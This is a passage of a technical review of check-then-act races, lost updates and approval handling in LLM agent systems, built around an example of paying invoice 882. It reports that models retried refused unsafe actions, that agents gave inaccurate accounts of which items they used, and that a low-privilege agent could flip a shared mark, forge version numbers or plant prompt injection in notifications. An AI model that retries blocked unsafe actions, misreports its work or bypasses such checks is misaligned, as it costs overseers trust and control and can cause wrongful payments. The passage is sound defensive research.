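Suppose the payments agent reads invoice 882 at 10:00 and the manager approves the payment at 10:10, but the supplier cancels the invoice in between:

| Time | What happens | Status of the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the invoice (the check) | Unpaid |
| 10:00:08 | The model proposes a payment of 700 units | Unpaid |
| 10:04:00 | The supplier cancels the invoice | Cancelled |
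| 10:10:00 | The manager approves the payment, with "unpaid" still on her screen | Cancelled |
| 10:10:01 | The payment service sends the money (the use) | Cancelled |

Comparing the payment with the approval record can't catch this TOCTOU fault, because the payee, account and amount are still the ones she approved. A person or a program has to check the invoice again.

In this example, the model took eight seconds and the manager almost ten minutes. Measured times for models are similar. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found an average of 1.70 seconds between a tool call that read something and a later call that relied on it. Agents that work from screenshots are slower. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the action across ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3 to 13. Human review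 usually adds far more, because a request may wait hours before anyone opens it.

### How likely a fact is to be out of date

If a fact changes at random, at a steady average rate of λ times an hour, the probability that it changes at least once in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For a fact that changes once an hour on average, λ is 1. Thirty seconds is 1/120 of an hour, so P = 1 − e^(−1/120), or about 0.8%. Other intervals give:

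| Time between check and action | Chance that the fact has changed |
|---|---|
| 6.5 seconds | 0.2% |
| 30 seconds | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 4 hours | 98% |

The chance also grows with the number of facts. If a payment depends on three such facts that change independently, the chance that at least one changes within ten minutes is 39%.

These figures are illustrative. Real changes often come in clusters, such as at month-end, and many don't affect the payment. The formula also assumes that nobody times a change deliberately. If a supplier's bank details change once a year, the chance of a change in a given ten minutes is about 0.002%. But an attacker who can edit the supplier's record can wait for the check and then change the details, so the average rate doesn't measure the risk of an attack.

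Approvals can go out of date quickly even without an attacker. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had become invalid eight simulator steps later. A step has no fixed length in seconds, so these rates can't be applied to a payments office.

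The researchers then gave each approval its own expiry time, based on how close the situation was to the limit and how fast it had been changing:

time the approval lasts = distance from the limit ÷ recent average change per step

Suppose the manager approves an order at up to 600 units, the current price is 560, and the price has been moving by about 10 units a minute. The approval would last four minutes, the time the price would take to reach 600 at that rate. With this rule, the share of approvals that became invalid fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the improvement may come from refusing more actions, and a sudden price jump could still invalidate an approval before it expires. The rule is a sensible way to choose an expiry time, but the payment service should still check the price just before paying.

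### TOCTOU-Bench and three partial defences

Rashidi's survey includes only two dedicated studies of TOCTOU faults in agents. In the earlier one, Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a TOCTOU fault needs a check and a later action. This left 66 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work.

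The researchers manually reviewed the correct sequence of tool calls for each of the 66 tasks. They marked a task as vulnerable if a later call assumed that something read by an earlier call hadn't changed. They found 56 vulnerable tasks, where a change could cause a mistake, but this count doesn't measure how often agents make one.

The researchers tested three defences with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Result on its own |
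|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewrites the user's request so that it asks for fresh checks at the moment of action | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | GPT-4o marks pairs of tools that could form a risky check and action, and ordinary code halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair | Caught 25% of vulnerable sequences supplied with the benchmark, and 14% in the agent's own plans |
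| Tool fusing | One combined tool replaces a marked pair | The average gap in Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three together, the share of executed trajectories (records of the steps an agent took) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain how they counted these trajectories, and the 12% is hard to reconcile with their hand count, in which 55 of 66 plans, or 83%, were vulnerable. The 12% may include only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, the count left out most of the vulnerable trajectories.

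The small gain isn't surprising. The requests were already explicit, so the agent had little choice of tools even after they were rewritten, and better wording can't make a tool check anything when it acts. The monitor assessed each pair of tools from their descriptions, without using the user's request or the agent's plan. Fusing relied on the monitor to find the pairs, so any pair the monitor missed stayed unfused.

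Fusing also shortens the gap without closing it. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote a Slack message before the fused tool looked up the channel list again and sent the message. A second lookup helps only if the code compares its result with the first and stops when the difference matters.

### Browser agents and changing pages

Web pages often change within seconds of loading, with no attacker involved. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that can operate a browser. They used nine pages of their own and five real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. Each of the 14 cases involved one of three kinds of change:

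| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The other three agents passed all the layout cases because they selected links and buttons by their identity in the page's code. The failing agents clicked a position on the screen, where something else had since appeared. Selecting a button by its identity doesn't protect against a price change, because the agent still presses the button it intended to and buys at the changed price.

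The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to happen while the agents were planning. On the two price sites, an agent failed if it reported a price that was a few seconds old. The results therefore show that these agents don't check again before acting, but not how often this harms users.

Jiang and colleagues also built a repair. While the agent plans, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record and, if the page has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, with ten runs of each case. The agent failed all 14 cases without the repair, but no run failed with it. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference.

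The repair added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically needs to plan one. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, page changes aimed at this gap succeeded twice in one test and three times in the other. This rate is low, but an attacker who can try thousands of times will probably succeed.

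A cancelled action also leaves the user's task unfinished. The researchers acknowledge that rotating advertisements could repeatedly stop the agent needlessly, but they don't report how often this happens. The monitor also can't detect a price that has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the page. Xu found a similar limit on desktops, where comparing screenshots caught almost none of the changes with no visible trace.

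### Comparing the repairs

Checking again just before acting reduces the gap for invoice 882 from ten minutes to a fraction of a second. To remove the gap completely, the system that stores the fact has to make the check part of the action. For a payment database that the company controls, the options are:

| Repair | What the payment service does |
|---|---|
| Check again | Reads the invoice, and if it is still unpaid, releases the payment in a separate step |
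| Act on a stated version | Tells the database to release the payment only if the invoice record is still version 17 |
| Combine check and action | Tells the database to release the payment only if the invoice is still unpaid and the supplier is still active |
| Hold a reservation | Freezes the invoice before asking the manager, then releases the payment or ends the freeze |

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared repairs like these on the PostgreSQL database, using infrastructure tasks such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. They tested each repair with 1,600 harmful changes and 1,600 harmless ones, timed to fall between the check and the write if the repair left a gap.

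| Repair | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,600 | 0 | 0.22 ms |
| Check again, then write | 1,600 | 0 | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the version is the same | 0 | 1,280 | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the listed conditions still hold | 0 | 0 | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0 | 0 | 0.52 ms |

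A second check was no better than no check when the change always came between that check and the write. When changes were timed randomly, the rate of unsafe writes with a second check never rose above 0.2% in any setting, while 66% of writes with no check were unsafe in one busy setting. Checking again therefore protects well against accidents but poorly against an attacker who can control the timing.

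The version check stopped every harmful change, but it also stopped 80% of the harmless ones. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, explain the problem with an £80 refund that is waiting for approval under a limit of £100:

| Change while the refund waits | Is the refund still right? |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes |
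| The limit falls to £50 | No |
| Another worker issues the refund | No |

All four changes give some record a new version, so a simple version check would stop the refund each time. Lyu and colleagues instead record the conditions that justify the refund and re-check only those that a change could affect. Their method gave the right answer in all 15 test cases, but they had written both the conditions and the expected answers, and the tests didn't use a language model. A company that adopts the method has to write its own conditions.

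Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that their listed conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it, and all five got through. The version check would have stopped three of them, because those changes were to the record itself. The other two changes were in separate tables, so neither check could detect them.

When the company knows which facts matter to a payment, it makes sense to combine checking them and making the payment in a single step. For an unfamiliar record, a version check is safer, as long as the manager doesn't mind some unnecessary approval requests. For example, if the agent relied on version 17 of the supplier's record and a colleague then corrected the supplier's phone number, the manager would have to approve the payment again.

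The harness should store a record's version number when it reads the record, because a model can copy the number wrongly. In tests with three small models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the check used the model's number, and none did when it used the stored one. The error caused an unsafe write when a model wrote a higher number than it had seen and the record then changed to that version, so the check passed.

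The harness also has to tell the model why it refused an action. When four small models learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, they tried the same unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. For invoice 882, "payment refused because the supplier cancelled the invoice at 10:04" is much better than "version conflict". The database must still refuse every repeat of the unsafe action.

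Locks work well for operations that take milliseconds, but the company can't lock a record for hours while the manager is in meetings. A reservation with an expiry time is more practical for human review. For example, a supplier might hold a quoted price until 10:30. The drawback is that nobody else can use what the company has reserved, and if the manager never answers, the reservation has to expire without her decision.

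### When someone else runs the system

The payments company can change its own database but not the bank's, a supplier's shop or a public website. The available repairs then depend on what the outside system supports:

| What the outside system supports | What the harness should do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional requests | Send the expected version or condition with the action | Facts stored in other systems may change |
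| Limits within an order | State the highest acceptable price in the order itself | Terms the order doesn't mention may change |
| Reservations | Reserve first, ask the manager, then confirm | The reservation may expire before she answers |
| None of these | Check again immediately before acting, then check the result | A change may fall in the remaining gap |

Conditional requests are common. HTTP, the protocol of the web, supports them with a header called If-Match. The server gives each version of a record a tag, and the client returns the tag when it asks for a change. If the record has changed since the server issued the tag, the server refuses the request. Zheng and colleagues list similar features in Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and in Amazon's DynamoDB database. A company can use these features without controlling the outside system, but it should send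 an outdated tag as a test to confirm that the server refuses it.

Ordinary clicks on a web page have no such condition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click with the state it expects, and carry out the click only if that state still holds. No general feature like this exists yet. If a shop offers both a website and an API with conditional requests, the agent should use the API for purchases.

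The gap between check and action is hardest to close when the fact is in one system and the action happens in another. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the software asked a separate service whether the agent had permission and then wrote to the database. Permission was withdrawn between these two steps 320 times, and each time this led to an unsafe write. Zheng and colleagues suggest having the permission service issue a token that the database checks as part of the write. The database must also recognize tokens that are no longer valid, or an old one would cause the same fault.

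The bank can check the account balance as it pays invoice 882, but it doesn't know whether the supplier has cancelled the invoice. Lyu and colleagues recommend refusing an irreversible action when the system performing it can't check the facts the action depends on. Applied strictly, this rule would stop most supplier payments. For ordinary invoices, the company could reasonably check the supplier's messages just before paying and ask for the money back if a cancellation arrives too late. For a large payment, it should first get the supplier to confirm the invoice and agree not to cancel it before a stated time.

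## Keeping agents from overwriting each other's work

The payments company's own agents can also make each other's information out of date. Suppose agents A and B both pay suppliers from one account and keep its balance in a shared record:

| Time | What happens | Balance in the record | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A reads the balance | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10:00:02 | B reads the balance | 1,000 | 0 |
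| 10:00:08 | A pays 700 and writes the new balance, 1,000 − 700 | 300 | 700 |
| 10:00:11 | B pays 700 and writes the new balance, 1,000 − 700 | 300 | 1,400 |

The agents have spent 1,400 units from an account that held 1,000, and the record still shows 300 left. This is a lost update. B calculated its new balance from the original 1,000, so its write erased A's deduction. Neither agent gets an error message, and the next agent to read the record will treat the 300 as available.

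A version check prevents this too. Both agents read version 17 of the record. A's write succeeds and creates version 18, so the database rejects B's write. When B reads the record again, it finds 300, which is too little for its payment. The payment service has to make this write before it sends the money, because a rejection after the transfer can't stop the payment.

### Stale reads and changing tool lists

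A stale read can cause harm even when the agents write to different records. Suppose a planning agent reads October's budget of 5,000 units and drafts a payment schedule totalling 4,500. While it is drafting, a budget agent cuts the budget to 3,000. The planning agent then saves its schedule. Nobody else has changed the schedule, so a version check on it passes, and the company has scheduled 1,500 units more than it budgeted. To catch this, the database would also have to check the budget's version, which requires a record that the planning agent read the budget.

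An agent's list of tools can change during planning too. For example, an agent may plan a refund with a refund tool that an administrator removes before the agent calls it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, calls this a phantom tool. The call may fail. It is worse if a different tool now has the same name, because the call may succeed and do something the agent didn't plan.

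The harness can check just before the call that the tool still exists in the form the agent saw, or it can keep using the list from the start of the step. Khan proves, in a model of the system, that either method prevents the mismatch. For payments, the check is safer because with the old list, the agent could keep using a tool that the administrator may have removed for security reasons.

### When a race becomes a security fault

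Suppose the company limits its agents' combined spending to 1,000 units a day, and each agent checks the day's total before it pays. If ten agents read a total of zero at the same moment and each pays 700, every payment passes the check and they spend 7,000 units. An outsider could cause this deliberately by sending ten invoices at once.

An agent can also use a permission after it has been revoked, as happened in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The time between the permission check and the action is longer if the harness checks permissions only when a model call begins.

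A low-privilege agent can also use shared data to influence a more powerful one. Suppose the payments agent pays only for goods marked "received", and a warehouse agent that can't make payments can edit that mark. The warehouse agent can change the mark to "received" just before the payments agent reads it, then change it back after the payment. A version check won't detect this, because the record doesn't change between the read and the payment. The check also doesn't test whether the writer had the authority to make the change, so the company has to restrict who can edit any record that can trigger a payment.

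### Waiting, wasted work and remaining conflicts

Databases have handled races for decades, but their operations usually take milliseconds. A model call takes seconds or minutes, and an agent's whole task may take hours, so the same controls cost much more:

| Control | Waiting | Wasted work | Conflicts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces | None until the agents combine their work | Work based on an outdated copy | Changes that combine cleanly but contradict each other |
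| Locks | Up to the length of another agent's task | The work of an agent stopped to end a deadlock | Data that the locks don't cover |
| Version checks | None | Up to the whole task, after each conflict | Reads that the check doesn't include |
| Merging | An extra model call or a human review | Less, because both versions survive | Contradictions that the merge misses |

Running agents one at a time avoids races but is slower. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper by the same author on a different system, reports tests in which four agents took 22.1 seconds in sequence and 5.3 seconds in parallel.

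Separate workspaces work well for coding. Each agent edits its own copy of the files, and a program such as Git combines the copies at the end. Git detects competing edits to the same lines, but not when one agent renames a function that another agent's new code still calls. The method doesn't work for a bank account or a running server, because actions such as payments only take effect on the real system.

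A simpler form of separation gives each agent its own records to write. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CoAgent* why this isn't enough, using a real run on a cluster of servers. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its program. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services, which would later take a small share of live traffic. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and B read the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but B had set up the trial copy with the faulty version, which would run once the copy started taking traffic. The agents had never written to the same item, and the result would have been correct if either had finished before the other started.

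Locks would have prevented this, but each agent needs a lock on everything it reads, and agents read a lot. In ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict, locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial. In a deadlock, each agent waits for a lock the other holds, so the system has to stop one and undo its work. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked one at a time. With version checks, they were 0.93 times as fast as when they worked one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because each conflict made an agent start again.

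Khan's paper on verified detection reports much lower costs. Checking everything an agent had read before accepting its write added about 8% to token use in one of three workloads and no detectable cost in the others. The difference probably comes from how often the agents conflicted. In a separate set of 155 sessions with heavy conflict, the cost was close to

extra tokens ≈ 1.08 × share of writes refused

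Agents would use about 11% more tokens if the system refused one write in ten, and about 97% more if it refused nine in ten. Some of the low token use may also reflect work that never got done. In a workload with an editor and a reviewer, both locking and version checks discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

An agent can also run out of retries. When 16 agents wrote to one item in the S-Bus tests, 85.6% of attempts conflicted. If conflicts were independent, an agent with five attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.856⁵, or about 54%. (Khan gives 47%, which doesn't match the paper's formula.) A low-privilege agent that can't make payments could therefore stop a payments agent from finishing by repeatedly changing a record.

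Merging avoids these retries by combining the two versions, but a language model may combine them differently each time. Khan had GPT-4o-mini merge each of 45 pairs of conflicting changes twice, using the same request. In two thirds of the pairs, the two results shared less than 60% of their words. This shows inconsistent wording but not necessarily errors, since different wording can have the same meaning. Merging took a median of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 for refusing one change and retrying.

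For the payments company, it makes sense to let agents prepare invoices without locks and have the payment service update the balance with a version or condition check. No agent should hold a lock while its model is running.

### S-Bus and what an agent has read

The planning agent's mistake went unnoticed because the database had no record that the agent had read the budget. S-Bus, which Khan described in May 2026, sits between the agents and their shared data and automatically records what they read. When an agent fetches an item, S-Bus logs the item and its version. When the agent saves something, S-Bus compares every logged version with the current one and rejects the write if any has changed. The agent then has to read the new data and try again.

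In 200 direct tests, S-Bus refused every outdated write and accepted every current one. Khan also had four agents design a data pipeline together, each writing its own part and reading the others'. When S-Bus's check was off, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 when it was on. In a larger test, PostgreSQL and Redis, two ordinary databases, prevented outdated writes as reliably as S-Bus. Across the three systems, 427,308 attempted writes met a conflict, and none was accepted on the basis of outdated data.

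Khan also used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified description of a system. It found no violation in 20.8 million states with three agents, or in 2.8 million states of a smaller version with four. A separate machine-checked proof covers any number of agents but relies on one unproved mathematical assumption. Both check the algorithm rather than S-Bus's code, so a programming mistake could still break the guarantee.

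They also cover only the reads in the log. In 8,400 steps of coding work, agents made 73.9% of their references to shared items without fetching the item in the same step. Often they had fetched it earlier and were relying on the copy in their context. S-Bus keeps its log for the whole session, so it can still check those items. In a later test, the log contained 99.8% of the items the agents said they had used.

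However, the agents' reports were unreliable. A human annotator checked a sample of 400 pairs of steps and items and judged that 49% of the items the agents claimed to have used had played no part in the step. A language model acting as judge put the figure at 32%. Khan lowers the estimate of the log's coverage to below 70% to allow for this, but an agent's false claim doesn't show that the log missed a genuine read. The larger uncertainty is how many items agents used without reporting them. The harness should log reads itself, because an agent's own list would cause needless conflicts over items it never used.

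The retry also has to include a new model call. In one of Khan's tests, software fetched the new version of an item after an agent mentioned it, but didn't make the model rewrite its work. The log was now up to date, so the write passed the check, and the result was as wrong as with no check.

S-Bus checks for and blocks outdated writes, but it doesn't ensure that agents agree with each other. When four agents all wrote to one item, the final text contradicted itself in all 90 trials with the check on and in 77 of 90 with it off. More of the agents' conflicting contributions survived with the check on. When each agent had its own item, the output was coherent in all 300 trials either way. These results give no evidence that blocking outdated writes improved the agents' work, though they rest on a language model's judgements, which no person validated.

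S-Bus also relies on agents not forging requests. An agent could get around the check by sending a false version number or another agent's name, so S-Bus prevents accidental overwrites but isn't a security boundary.

### CoAgent and repair by the model

Refusing a write can discard an hour of work because of one changed detail. CoAgent, published in June 2026, lets the agent keep its work and asks the model to repair the part that is out of date:

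1. CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. The final result should match what would have happened if they had run one at a time in that order.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and writes, and reversible tools also come with a way to undo their changes.
3. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent before its next action. The model decides whether its plan is affected and corrects only the affected part.
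4. If two writes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in the right order.
5. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

Notifications go only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones, because otherwise two agents could keep changing their plans in response to each other forever. In the server example, CoAgent told agent B that A had repaired the service. B then changed the program version in its trial copy and kept everything else. The same task took these times under each method:

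| Method | Time | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Version checks | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |

In ten trials on each of all ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of running one agent at a time, because in five of the 100 trials a model received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

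Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results match its chosen order if the model judges every notification correctly. The five failures break that assumption, so the proof doesn't guarantee correct results in practice. The tests also used only two agents at a time, one inexpensive model (DeepSeek v4 flash) and tasks chosen to conflict, so the speed-up may not carry over to ordinary work.

CoAgent would help the payments company less than these figures suggest. Agents could prepare invoices in parallel, but each would have to wait for the agents ranked above it before making a payment. Notifications also put one agent's data into another's context. If a low-privilege agent can write that data, the data could include a prompt injection, which would reach the other agent just as it was reconsidering its plan. Lyu and colleagues didn't test hostile agents.

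### Four anomalies and a verified detector

A company that doesn't prevent these faults can at least look for them in its records. Khan's June 2026 paper defines four anomalies precisely enough for a program to detect:

| Anomaly | Example in the payments company |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | B pays from a balance that A has already reduced |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a refund tool that an administrator removed during planning |
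| Causal cascade | An agent schedules a payment for an order, another agent's work on that order is undone, and the payment stays |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent asks to freeze an account and then notify its owner, but the notice goes out first |

The paper treats a fifth anomaly separately, in which two agents read different copies of the same record. For stale generation, the detector looks for two agents and a shared item where

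B's read < A's write < B's write, and the value B read ≠ the value A wrote

The inequalities compare times. In the opening example, B read 1,000 at 10:00:02, A wrote 300 at 10:00:08, and B wrote at 10:00:11, so the detector would flag B's payment.

Khan proved, using software that checks each step of the proof, that the detector finds every case in a recorded history that fits the definition, and nothing else. For causal cascades, this holds only for a broader definition that also covers harmless reads of values that existed before the log began. The detector can't find a conflict that involves a read missing from the log.

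The paper also proves that locking always prevents stale generation, as does checking all of an agent's reads before it finishes. A common database method that checks reads only when the agent writes something can miss it, because an agent can read old data, write nothing and pass its conclusion to another agent in a message. This happened in 3 of 100 sessions in which agents sorted and resolved support tickets. The proofs about the other three anomalies concern models of a system and small programs built from them, not the systems Khan ran in the main tests.

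Khan's evidence from running systems is more limited. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 100% of sessions in one workload, 35% in another and 1% in the third. Khan designed the workloads to produce more or fewer conflicts, so these rates don't show how common the fault is. A system that tracks dependencies prevented causal cascades in all 120 replayed sessions where an agent had withdrawn a plan. Khan tested phantom tools and reordering only in simulation, with 1,000 cases each. All of these cases failed without protection, and none failed with it.

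Khan also reproduces a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test, and shows LangGraph returning tool effects in the wrong order. These cases show that the faults can occur in existing software as well as in a model, but they don't show how often.

An outdated value may not affect an agent's decision, even when the step that used it is correctly flagged. Khan reran some flagged steps with the current value, and the decision changed in anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent's role. An agent that assesses a document depends on its latest version, while one that produces something independently may not use the shared value at all.

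### Are most multi-agent failures concurrency failures?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really concurrency failures. They limit the claim to agents that share changing data while their models work. As evidence, they reinterpret failure rates from two earlier studies, Silo-Bench and MAST:

| Failure in the original study | Share | Cause according to Yang and colleagues | Another possible cause |
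|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit too early (Silo-Bench) | 37.2% | Nothing makes them wait for each other | An agent wrongly thinks it has enough information |
| Agents don't reach agreement (Silo-Bench) | 29.9% | They hold conflicting versions of the data | They draw different conclusions from the same data |
| Agents work at cross purposes (MAST) | 36.9% | They read outdated or inconsistent data | One misunderstands or ignores another |

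The categories describe what went wrong but not whether timing caused it. A race condition should disappear when the agents run one at a time in a suitable order, but the figures don't include that test. Researchers also interpret MAST's cross-purposes category differently. Lyu and colleagues say it includes agents using the same resource without knowing about each other, while Khan considers it a different kind of failure from concurrency. Khan also argues that current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data, and mentions a result of 0 in 600 on MAST traces, which is consistent with few conflicts but doesn't measure how often writes would collide.

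Yang and colleagues have better evidence in a comparison from CAID, a system for coding agents. Agents with separate workspaces scored 63.3%, while agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, which was lower than the 57.2% a single agent scored. Here the researchers changed the control instead of relabelling the failures. Some other examples from Yang and colleagues are weaker. Removing the task plan from a system called CodeR cut its success rate from 22% to 10%, but a plan also helps agents decide what to do.

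The CoAgent tests come closest to separating failures caused by conflicts between agents from other failures. Pairs of tasks that usually succeeded one at a time failed in 87% of trials when they ran together without coordination, but Lyu and colleagues had chosen those pairs to conflict. A company could estimate what share of its own agents' failures comes from conflicts by rerunning failed tasks several times, both together and one at a time. It needs both kinds of rerun because a model may succeed on a second attempt by chance.

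## Carrying a decision through pauses, restarts and retries

Rerunning a task is harmless if the agents only prepare invoices, but it may pay an invoice twice if the first run already paid it. A workflow that waits hours for a manager's approval will sometimes restart before or after she answers, so it needs a record of her decision and of what it has already done.

Suppose the manager approves payments A and B and rejects payment C. The server restarts after A has gone out. To continue correctly, the workflow must have stored four things:

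| What to store | In this example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The pending actions | The payee, account and amount of each payment | The agent writes a payment again, perhaps differently |
| The decision | A and B approved, C rejected | The manager has to decide again |
| Its conditions | B may go out only if 200 units stay in the account | B goes out after another payment has used the reserve |
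| The work still to do | A is paid, B is not | The workflow pays A twice or never pays B |

The last item is the easiest to forget, because a stored approval doesn't make anything run.

### Two duties after a decision

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define two duties that follow from a decision. A rejected action must not happen, even if something later reverses it. An approved action must finish within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible, still authorised, and its conditions still hold. The workflow can calculate what it owes at any moment:

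unfinished work = actions the latest decision authorises − actions confirmed complete

After the restart, this gives {A, B} − {A} = {B}. It makes sense to test both that the agent finishes approved actions and that it doesn't perform rejected ones, because an agent could pass the first test alone by doing everything, or the second alone by doing nothing.

The researchers first tested three language models as customer-service agents for a simulated shop. Each model faced 100 situations twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models finished 293 of the 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. GPT-6.1-Sol left four approved tasks unfinished, Claude Haiku 5.5 left three, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left none.

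In five of the seven failures, the model asked for confirmation again instead of finishing. One of these requests was arguably right, because the model had found a price difference to disclose. In one of the other two failures, a model confused two addresses, and in the other, a model lost track of an approved exchange during a longer conversation.

After a further 3,300 approvals, 68 tasks (about 2%) remained unfinished. Restating the exact approved action in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the gain came from only three tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same change made two tasks more reliable and three less reliable, so restating the action isn't a dependable fix. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the 2% figure isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary work.

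### Approved work that never runs

The software around the model lost approved work more often. In CrewAI 1.15.37, a framework for building agents, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. The fault involved workflows with a join, which waits for several parallel branches, or a router, which chooses the next step. If the workflow paused partway through a join, CrewAI kept the approval and the finished branch's result but lost the record that the join was still waiting for the approved branch. As a result, the scheduler did not run that branch after the restart.

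Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI's code so that it restored the join's record and ran the steps still waiting behind joins and routers. All 672 approved actions then finished. The 672 rejections had held without the repair. The researchers made both changes together, so the test doesn't show what each contributed.

The 672 trials also cover only 42 proposed actions, each tested 16 times on average. The failure rate of exactly half probably reflects how many test conditions included the faulty kind of pause. The trials are good evidence of the fault and its repair, but not of how often a deployed workflow would lose an approval.

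In three tasks, an agent running on Google's ADK 2.14.0 proposed two order cancellations, and the reviewer approved both. When one reply contained both approvals, ADK carried out only one cancellation, in every task and with every model. It carried out both when the approvals arrived one after another or in separate replies. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph handled the same proposals without this loss, so parallel approvals don't have to cause it. Until a company has tested a fix, it can have its approval screen send each answer separately, even if the reviewer clicks "approve both".

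### Approvals that no longer apply

An approval can also remain in effect when it shouldn't. In tests of Agno 3.1.12, the user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. While the transfer waited, another authorised payment reduced the balance. Agno still made the transfer in all four trials with each of three models. It had kept the approval but didn't enforce the condition when the run resumed.

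In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one in the message that resumed the run. Agno made the old transfer before it processed the message, again in all four trials with each model. The user's change was in the conversation, but the stored approval hadn't changed. These results come from four banking cases, and the procedure differed between models, so they show how the fault works, not how common it is.

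The study tested no repair for either fault. Checking the reserve just before payment would fix the first. Fixing the second requires a withdrawal to change the approval record before the run can continue. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this when instructions change during a task. The software holds each external action until a final check, and every change of instruction takes the same lock as that check. If the withdrawal comes first, the check detects it and stops the old transfer. No outdated action got through in 300 deliberately difficult tests, but the tests didn't cover recovery from a crash.

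### Workflows that act after Reject

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows by connecting steps in a diagram. Deng and colleagues examined 100 public n8n workflows and could compare the effects of Approve and Reject in 59. After Reject, 55 held back the protected action and four carried it out.

Three of the four workflows waited for an answer but didn't check what it was, so even after a rejection they would have sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth correctly followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status field to "Approved". Changing the value to "Pending" fixed it. The obvious repair for the other three is to check the answer before acting, though the researchers didn't test this.

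All four workflows contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them. The 6.8% failure rate applies only to this sample, because the researchers selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret.

### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

Even if the workflow remembers everything, it may not know whether its last action succeeded. Suppose the payment service sends 700 units for invoice 882, and the network fails just after the bank pays:

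| Time | What happens | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10:01 | The payment service asks the bank to pay 700 | 0 |
| 10:10:02 | The bank pays, but its reply never arrives | 700 |
| 10:10:32 | The service gives up waiting and sends the request again | 700 |
| 10:10:33 | The bank treats this as a new payment | 1,400 |

The service can't distinguish this from a failure in which the request never reached the bank. If it never retries, some approved payments won't go out, but if it always retries, it will sometimes pay twice.

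An idempotency key solves this by making a repeated request take effect only once. The service creates a key, such as "invoice-882-payment", stores it, and sends it with the request. The bank saves the key and the result as it pays. When the second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the saved result without paying again, so the total stays at 700.

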